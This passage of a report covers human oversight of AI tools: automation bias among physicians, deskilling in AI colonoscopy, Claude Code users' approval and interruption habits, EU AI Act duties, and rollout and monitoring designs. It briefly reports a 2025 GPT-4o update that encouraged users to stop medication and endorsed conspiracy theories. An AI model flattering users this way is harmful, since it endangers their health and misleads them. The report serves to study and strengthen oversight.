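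The trial shows that the training did not fully protect the doctors from flawed advice. It doesn't show how much worse they did than they would have without ChatGPT, because both groups had access to it. Some of the 14-point difference between the groups may come from missing the help that correct advice would have given, rather than from being misled.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) avoided that problem by having 46 physicians answer dermatology questions alone before they saw an AI's answer and its sources. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones. In 48 cases, the physician was right at first and the AI was wrong. Physicians kept their original answer in 31 of these cases (65%). They did so in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought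 none of the AI's sources supported its answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did.

The groups are small, and the researchers did not randomise how convincing the sources looked, so the second group may have contained harder questions. But the gap is large, which suggests that some seeded errors should come with plausible evidence. A test with only obvious errors would have overstated these physicians' skill at oversight.

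Some trials report much less automation bias. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists adopted a wrong AI answer in a way that caused harm in 12 of 5,264 observations, or 0.2%. But the AI was wrong in only 120 of those observations, so the rate was 10% when the AI made an error. It would be higher if it excluded cases that the pathologists would have got wrong anyway. The 0.2% mostly reflects the quality of the model, so a hospital could not use it to predict what would happen with a worse one.

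In another pathology experiment, *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), experts abandoned a correct judgement for the AI's wrong one in 38 of 560 assessments and corrected a mistake of their own in 29. Time pressure did not make these reversals more common, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

Asking people how much they trust the AI is no substitute for testing them. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a small study mostly of nurses, participants reported less trust in the incorrect recommendations but still accepted half of them. One promising remedy is to make people commit to an answer before seeing the AI's, which helped in a randomised experiment with trainee teachers, *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*.

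### Did AI make colonoscopists worse?

Long use of an AI tool could also erode the skill people need to check it. An AI that highlights growths on a colonoscopy screen will miss some, and the doctor has to find those unaided. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that introduced such a tool in late 2021. After that, the date of the examination determined whether the AI was on. The study compares colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the introduction with those done without it in the three months after, leaving out each centre's first 100 procedures with the new system.

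The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before they started using the AI, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, with the AI off, they found at least one in 145 of 648 patients (22.4%). The difference was 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and adjusting for patients' age and sex hardly changed it.

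The study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so other changes that winter could explain the drop. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity to take patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. The doctors may have been seeing different patients or working faster. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the study did not report how long the doctors spent examining the bowel, which strongly affects how much they find.

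The results with the AI switched on also fit poorly with the deskilling explanation. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of those patients, no better than their rate without AI a few months earlier, although a trial of the same device had found a relative increase of about 20%. A change in patients or workload would lower detection both with and without AI. Loss of skill could do so too, but only if it outweighed the AI's help. The drop in detection without AI was also uneven. The rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five female doctors and from 25.2% to 22.4% among the 14 men, so the five women accounted for about two thirds of the missing detections.

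van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a published letter, proposed that doctors may have shifted their attention to other parts of the job, which becomes unsafe only if nobody preserves the skills needed when the AI fails. They recommended measuring performance with and without AI separately and scheduling regular practice with it off. In their reply, Budzyń and two colleagues called their own study hypothesis-generating.

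By contrast, a longer study found no decline in detection without AI. *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025), an editorial, describes this work by Okumura and colleagues, which covered more than 4,700 matched colonoscopies at one centre over three years. Doctors who already found adenomas in at least 25% of patients improved, and the others stayed about the same. The team included developers of the AI system and studied only one centre, but three years is a better test of lasting effects than three months. Together, the two studies leave it open whether AI erodes this skill.

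### Do experienced users check less or check better?

Usage records show how people's oversight habits change, but not whether errors get through. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people who had used Claude Code for about 750 sessions let it run without any approvals in over 40% of sessions, about twice the rate for new users. The more experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for new users. (A turn is the work Claude does between user messages.) Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, in which experienced users stop approving each step and instead watch for problems.

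That is plausible, but more interruptions do not necessarily mean better monitoring. A user who approves each step can stop a bad one by refusing it, whereas a user who has turned approvals off can only interrupt. Some of the rise would therefore occur even if users monitored no better. In a sample of interruptions, Claude judged that users were supplying missing technical context or corrections in 32% of cases, and reacting to Claude being slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%. The figures also compare different people, and those who reach 750 sessions may have been more confident programmers from the start.

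The case against step-by-step approval is stronger. Testers refused the seeded dangerous command about 17% of the time early in a session and about 5% of the time after 50 or more earlier requests. Those who reached 50 requests may have been the fastest clickers, so fatigue may not explain the whole decline. The testers also had nothing of their own at risk, and Anthropic published the results to support replacing manual approvals with an automated check. But even a refusal rate twice as high would be poor. The programmer Simon Willison agreed in his comments on the change that asking people to click "OK" every few steps will not keep them safe.

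People do push back when the question deserves thought. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it proposes, compared with 3% of its permission requests. Many of the plan rejections are presumably about taste rather than errors, but they show that users are reading the plans.

Whether fewer approvals mean worse oversight depends on what users do with the attention they save. Suppose a session includes 200 commands, ten of them dangerous. Someone who reviews every command by hand might stop 14% of the dangerous ones, as the testers did. Someone who reads only the commands that look risky might stop 60% of the dangerous ones they read. If they read five of the ten, they stop 30% overall. If they read only two, they stop 12%, which is less than if they had reviewed all 200. They also have to interrupt Claude before the harm is done, for example before it publishes a password.

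Nobody can tell the two kinds of user apart by their approval rates. A fair test would insert the same dangerous actions into both groups' sessions, in a setting where the actions could do no damage, and count how many each group stopped before they took effect.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to remain aware of automation bias, understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

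Neither article requires anyone to measure an overseer's skill. An organisation could probably show that its staff had attended a course and had a button for rejecting the output, without knowing whether they catch 90% of the errors or 10%. Awareness of automation bias is a particularly weak standard, given that 20 hours of AI training did not protect the doctors in Pakistan from it. The Act is stricter about models, since Article 15 makes developers declare their systems' accuracy. EU rules already make baggage screeners' right to keep working depend on their measured hit rate, as the airport study describes.

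These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law that came into force in July postponed them. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the requirements for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, including hiring and credit, will now apply from 2 December 2027. For AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, including many medical devices, they will apply from 2028.

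## Planning a rollout so that the causes can be told apart

Many of these arguments remain unsettled because of how people introduced the tool. The Turkish hospital, for example, never used its two devices in the same year, and better statistics cannot make up for the missing same-year comparison. But an organisation that has not yet launched its tool can still decide what to record, who starts when, and which version of the model each person gets.

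### What to record

The minimum record for each use has seven fields, along with the date:

| Field | Why the analyst needs it |
|---|---|
| User, as a code instead of a name | To follow each person's learning and notice who leaves |
| Previous uses of the tool and of this version | To estimate the learning effect |
| Model version | To link changes in results to updates |
| Prior risk of the task | To adjust for harder or easier work |
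| Model's output before any editing | To count the model's errors |
| What the user did with it | To count caught errors and errors the user introduced |
| Outcome | To count incidents |

"Version" should cover more than the model. *Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems* (Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues, 2022) defines an AI system as the algorithm together with its supporting software and hardware. By that definition, a redesigned screen makes a new version, which is sensible because the screen affects how many errors users notice.

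An expert also has to judge whether the outputs were right, which isn't practical for every use. A random sample may not be enough. If the model errs in 2% of uses, 200 sampled outputs will contain about four errors, too few to estimate the share that users catch. Separate tests of the model and its users give more information for the same amount of expert time.

### Testing the model and its users separately

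To test the model without its users, the organisation saves a set of real requests and replays them through each new version. Experts then mark the errors without knowing which version produced which output. Suppose the old version gets 20 of 1,000 requests wrong and the new one gets 40 wrong, including 15 that both get wrong. The update has fixed 5 errors and introduced 25. If the versions were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in 3,000. The same totals would be weaker evidence if each version had been tested on a different set of 1,000 requests, because a gap that large would then occur by chance about one time in 100. Replay also produces a list of the 25 new errors, which the organisation can show to its users.

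Replay has practical limits. A generative model can answer the same request differently each time, so each request needs several runs. In a task with many steps, later requests depend on the model's earlier answers, so a saved conversation may make no sense with a different model. People also adapt their requests to a new model, as they did in the image-generation experiment, so the saved requests go out of date. The organisation should therefore keep adding recent requests and run those through the old version too.

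An organisation can measure user learning by having each person check saved outputs, some of which contain errors, at fixed points such as before the first use and after 25 and 100 uses. The saved outputs never change, so a model update cannot affect the scores directly. People would remember the answers if they saw the same cases again, so the organisation needs several sets of similar difficulty and should randomise the order in which each person gets them. People probably check more carefully in a test than at work, so the scores are better evidence of whether ability has changed than of how many errors people catch on an ordinary day. Seeded errors measure the everyday catch rate more directly.

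When a new version arrives, the organisation adds a second standard set made from that version's errors and keeps the first. Suppose the model used to err in 2% of uses and practised users caught 90% of the errors, so 0.2% of uses led to incidents. After an update, incidents rise. The two tests might give any of these results:

| Model errors in replay | Old version's errors caught | New version's errors caught | Predicted incident rate | Likely cause |
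|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 90% | 90% | 0.4% | Model |
| 2% | 70% | 70% | 0.6% | Users |
| 2% | 90% | 70% | 0.6% | Interaction |
| 2% | 90% | 90% | 0.2% | Something else |

In the third row, the model makes no more errors than before and users catch the old kinds as well as ever, but they haven't learned to recognise the new kinds. In the last row, the tests predict no rise, so the organisation should look for harder tasks, less careful checking outside the test, or a change in how people report incidents.

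In real rollouts, both causes will often contribute. If the model's error rate rises from 2% to 3% and the users' catch rate falls from 90% to 80%, the incident rate triples from 0.2% to 0.6%. The model's decline alone would have added 0.1 percentage points, and the users' decline alone 0.2. The remaining 0.1 arises because the less careful users also have more errors to miss, so nobody can assign it to either cause alone.

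### Freezing, staggering and crossing

Tests can't replace results from real work. To separate model failures from user learning in those results, the organisation has to control who uses which version of the tool and when.

The simplest measure is to freeze the model while the first users learn. If incidents fall during the freeze, an update cannot be the reason. On the exponential learning curve in the earlier example, the extra risk falls by 95% after 75 uses, so at ten uses a week the freeze would last about eight weeks. Urgent safety fixes should still go out, and their dates should be recorded. Many AI tools run on the developer's servers, so the organisation also needs the developer to promise not to change the model without notice.

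The number of incidents could still fall during a freeze because the tasks got easier. Staggered starts address this by letting beginners be compared with practised users in the same week, as described earlier. Choosing the order at random prevents the keenest people from all going first.

Crossing means giving both versions to both kinds of user. When an update is ready, the organisation randomly assigns half of its new users and half of its practised users to the new version, and the rest to the old one. The results might look like this:

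| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| New users | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| Practised users | 0.2% | 0.5% |

Among new users, the new version halves the incident rate. Experienced users have more incidents with it than with the old version and do no better than beginners, so what they learned about the old version's errors has not carried over. An organisation that moved all its experienced users at once would have seen incidents rise from 0.2% to 0.5% and might have abandoned a better model. The experiment should run long enough to show how far the 0.5% falls with practice.

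All four cells are necessary. If only new users had the old version and only practised users had the new one, the organisation would be comparing 1.0% with 0.5%, and the difference could come from the model, the practice or both. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 0.2% and 0.5%, the organisation would also need about 6,000 uses in each of the two cells, and more if a few people account for most of the uses. Colleagues who sit together will swap tips about the two versions, so it may be better to assign whole teams to one version or the other.

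### When the effect grows with practice

A stepped-wedge trial is a formal version of the staggered start. Whole groups, such as hospital wards or offices, switch to the new tool one after another in random order until all of them have it. With four groups and five months, the schedule looks like this, where each number is how many months the group has had the tool:

| | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 | Month 5 |
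|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | – | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Group B | – | – | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Group C | – | – | – | 1 | 2 |
| Group D | – | – | – | – | 1 |

The standard analysis estimates one effect for the tool and assumes it stays the same from the first month onward. *How should a cluster randomized trial be analyzed?* gives an app for managing patients as an example of an intervention whose effect may be immediate and lasting, and surgery as one that may improve with experience. An AI tool is usually an app, but its effect may also improve with experience, as people learn to use it.

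If the effect does grow, the standard analysis can be badly wrong. Kenny, Voldal and colleagues (2021), in *Analysis of stepped wedge cluster randomized trials*, proved that its estimate is a weighted sum of the effects at each length of exposure, and that some of the weights can be negative. Let $\delta_1$ be the effect in a group's first month with the tool, $\delta_2$ in its second, and so on. If half of the variation in the groups' monthly averages comes from lasting differences between groups, their formula gives, for this schedule,

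$$\text{estimate} = 0.9\,\delta_1 + 0.3\,\delta_2 - 0.05\,\delta_3 - 0.15\,\delta_4$$

The weights add up to 1, so the estimate is right if the effect never changes. But suppose the tool causes 2 extra incidents per 1,000 uses in a group's first month, makes no difference in the second, and prevents 2 per 1,000 in the third and fourth. Over the four months, it prevents an average of 0.5 per 1,000. The standard analysis would give 1.8 + 0 + 0.1 + 0.3, or 2.2 extra incidents per 1,000 uses, which is higher than the effect in even the worst month.

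The error arises because the analysis compares beginners with practised groups. In month 5, every group has the tool. Groups A and B are doing well with it, and because the analysis assumes that all four groups benefit equally, it attributes part of their good results to the month. Group D has only just started, so the tool appears to be holding that group back.

It is realistic to assume that groups differ in lasting ways. Even if these differences account for only 5% of the variation between individual results, they account for 34% of the variation in group averages with 10 people per group each month, and 72% with 50. A simpler analysis that ignores these differences has weights of 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 and 0, none of them negative, but in this example it would still show 1 extra incident per 1,000 uses.

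Estimating a separate effect for each month of exposure removes the bias but needs much more data. According to Kenny, Voldal and colleagues (2026), in *Factors affecting power in stepped wedge trials*, the sample commonly has to be 1.5 to 3 times as large, and often larger still. In some designs, adding people to the existing groups is never enough and the trial needs more groups. A compromise is to estimate separate effects for only the first few months and assume a constant effect afterwards. This suits a tool whose effect levels off after a learning period, provided the researchers choose the length of that period in advance.

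The plateau is still the hardest part to estimate, because only group A reaches its fourth month in this schedule. Kenny and colleagues suggest that researchers who mainly want the long-term effect consider an ordinary parallel trial, in which some groups keep the old way of working throughout. In a trial of an AI tool, those groups would also provide a comparison when the model is updated, which is lost if every group has already switched. An update typically reaches everyone on the same date, so its effect depends on the calendar date, not on how long each group has used the tool. Lee, Turner and Kenny (2025), in *Analysis of Stepped‐Wedge Cluster Randomized Trials When Treatment Effects Vary*, treat change by calendar date and change by time since starting as different kinds that need different models. *Time-varying treatment effect models in stepped-wedge cluster-randomized trials with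 multiple interventions* (2025) finds that the bias can also affect trials of several interventions, so testing two versions of a tool in one stepped-wedge trial does not avoid it.

The analysis should also include each user's count of previous uses, as the joint model does, because beginners will join groups that have had the tool for months.

### A trial that plans for learning

The protocol *Balloon pressure monitoring for radial artery hemostasis after transradial coronary procedures* shows how easily a learning analysis can fall short even in a carefully planned trial. The trial tests a balloon that closes the wrist artery after a heart procedure and has a digital pressure gauge. To qualify, staff take a half-day course and then complete at least three supervised procedures on simulated or real patients. An independent board reviews safety after every 200 patients.

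The protocol counts the first 50 device patients as early experience, whoever treats them. Counting each staff member's own cases would fix that flaw, but there would still be too few events. The main outcome is a blocked artery, and the team hopes this will happen to no more than 1% of the device group. At that rate, the first 50 patients would have an average of 0.5 blockages, and about two even at the 4.3% expected with the usual method.

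The trial also measures how long it takes to stop the bleeding. Every patient can contribute data to this measure, although a faster procedure is not necessarily safer. The planned comparison does not use the half of the 818 patients who get the usual method over the same period. If their results also improve between the early and late parts of the trial, something other than practice with the device is probably responsible.

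### What the guidance asks for

Surgeons have an agreed sequence for testing new operations, called IDEAL after its stages: idea, development, exploration, assessment and long-term study. *No surgical innovation without evaluation* (Hirst, Philippou and colleagues, 2019) describes the current version. A few surgeons try the operation on a handful of patients, then refine it on a few tens more. They report every case in order, including when and why they changed the technique. In the exploration stage, many surgeons use a fairly settled version, and researchers measure each surgeon's learning curve to decide who is ready to join a randomised trial. Researchers then use registries to monitor for rare and late harms.

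This order prevents some of the problems in ROLARR and LACC, where people argued about surgeons' experience after the results were in. The order is harder to apply to AI. According to the *Summary of IDEAL Framework and Recommendations 2019* (2023), development ends when operators see no potential for further improvement, and the trial then tests a stable procedure, but developers of AI models never reach that point. Each substantial update could reasonably go back to a short exploration stage, with a replay, a new standard set and a small crossed comparison, before everyone gets it.

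DECIDE-AI, the guideline by Vasey and colleagues, covers early clinical studies of AI that supports doctors' decisions. Its 27 items include the model version, how often people used the AI, what changed during the study and when, how often users disagreed with the AI, and whether errors came from the AI, the surrounding software or hardware, or the user. The experts who wrote it disagreed about changing the AI during a study. Some researchers consider such changes impermissible in a comparative trial, but in an early study they can improve the tool if the team makes them safely and reports them.

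DECIDE-AI also lists users' learning curves, but a research team can satisfy that item by saying that it did not study them and why. The guideline sets standards for reporting, not for how to run a study. In *AI for glaucoma, Are we reporting well?*, Leonard-Hawkhead, Higgins and colleagues (2025) checked 19 studies against the guideline. The studies reported 85% of the generic items, such as objectives and conflicts of interest, but only 30% of the AI-specific ones. None cited the guideline, and about half were published before it, so the results are better evidence of what researchers leave out by default than of whether the guideline works.

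Official bodies that decide which devices to pay for have given even less guidance on learning. *Critical Review of European Health-Economic Guidelines* (Blüher, Saunders and colleagues, 2019) examined guidelines from 22 countries and found that 13 of the guidelines did not mention medical devices. The Dutch guideline told analysts to consider learning effects but did not explain how.

### Monitoring after release

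The EU's AI Act goes further on data collection than on overseers' skill. Article 72 requires developers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's life, following a written plan. Article 12 requires the systems to log events automatically, and Article 26 requires organisations that use them to keep the logs for at least six months. The EU has postponed the logging duties, among others. Six months may be too short to follow slow learners, and the Act does not generally require the logs to include a user's experience or the prior risk of the task.

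In the US, medical device manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions to the FDA. They can also agree with the FDA on a plan for specified future updates, then release those updates without a new application. Such a plan would be a good place to commit to replaying old cases and testing with practised users.

Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, cite a review in which only 9% of FDA-registered AI health tools had a plan for surveillance after release. The review looked for gaps in reporting, so some manufacturers may have plans that they have not published. Dolin and colleagues want monitoring to consist of formal tests with known error rates. One test looks for changes in the inputs, such as older patients or a new scanner. Another looks for a fall in the model's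 performance, $M$, that exceeds a tolerance, $\tau$, fixed in advance:

$$H_0: M_\text{before} - M_\text{after} \le \tau \qquad \text{against} \qquad H_1: M_\text{before} - M_\text{after} > \tau$$

If accuracy was 95% before release and the tolerance is 2 points, the test raises an alarm only when there is enough evidence that accuracy has fallen below 93%. Separating the two tests is useful because new kinds of patient do not always make a model less accurate. Dolin and colleagues also propose testing whether errors have become concentrated in particular groups. If accuracy rises from 90% to 94% for half of the patients and falls to 86% for the other half, the average stays at 90%.

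The proposal would be a good replacement for the occasional manual checks that Dolin and colleagues say are common now. But it compares the model's predictions with the truth, so it would not detect a decline in how well users check those predictions. It also does not cover generative models and is not designed to identify the cause of a failure.

### Responding to a signal

The organisation should write its response to a signal before launch, when nobody yet has a result to defend. Protecting people comes before finding the cause:

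1. On the day of the signal, return to the previous model version if the trouble began with an update. Otherwise, return to the old way of working or add a second reviewer for risky tasks, whichever is safest.
2. Save the requests, outputs and version details for the recent cases before anyone changes or deletes them.
3. Check for duplicate reports, changes in reporting and harder tasks.
4. Replay the saved cases, give users the standard sets, and compare new users with practised ones.
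5. Fix whatever was at fault, restart with a few teams, and reset the chart.

In most cases the organisation can stop using the tool and still investigate, because replay and standard cases do not require anyone to keep using it on real work. The objection to stopping early is that it destroys the evidence. De Leval, for example, changed many things at once when he retrained, and nobody can now say which of them mattered. A drop in incidents after the rollback is not proof that the update was to blame, because results tend to improve after a bad run anyway.

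Every chart produces some false alarms, so the first step after an alarm should be easy to reverse. Going back to the previous version for a few days usually does little harm if users still remember how that version fails.

*Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) describes what happened after OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, in April 2025. Users complained online that the model was encouraging people to stop taking their medication and endorsing conspiracy theories, and OpenAI withdrew the update about a week later. Dai and colleagues point out that the complaints worked because the problem was widespread and easy to joke about. A fault that affects a small group of users might never attract enough attention. They propose a permanent channel for reports about each AI system, with someone responsible for combining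 the reports and a decision in advance about which patterns should lead to which actions.

### What the design costs

A slower rollout delays the benefits of a good tool. In the earlier example, 1,000 users with 100 uses a month eventually have 200 incidents a month with the new tool, compared with 500 the old way. Starting them a month later therefore leads to 300 more incidents in the long run. If the new tool had settled at 0.8% instead of 0.2%, the same delay would have prevented 300 incidents. Staggering makes most sense when there is real doubt about whether the tool will settle above or below the old rate, and it adds no delay if the organisation could not have trained everyone at once.

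The record also creates privacy risks. Replay requires the organisation to keep real requests, which may include medical or commercial secrets, so it should keep only a sample, remove names and limit who can see it. A file of every error a user missed could also be used in a disciplinary hearing, and users who expect that will stop recording near misses. Vasey and colleagues concluded that users count as participants in a study of an AI tool and might reasonably be asked for consent. An organisation could also promise to use individual scores only for training and for deciding who may work unsupervised.

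Small organisations have the most trouble collecting enough data to compare incident rates. To have an 80% chance of telling an incident rate of 1% from one of 0.5%, a study needs about 4,700 uses in each group. An office with 500 uses a month would take 19 months to fill both groups, and the tool's developer would probably have replaced the model by then. The office can still run a replay and test its users, because both rely on counting errors, which are far more common than incidents. To compare incident rates, it needs to pool records with other organisations. Hirst and colleagues recommend shared registries that collect as little data as possible, as cheaply as possible, and define in advance which safety signals will trigger an analysis. They also warn that manufacturers often help to fund registries and do not want competitors to see their data.
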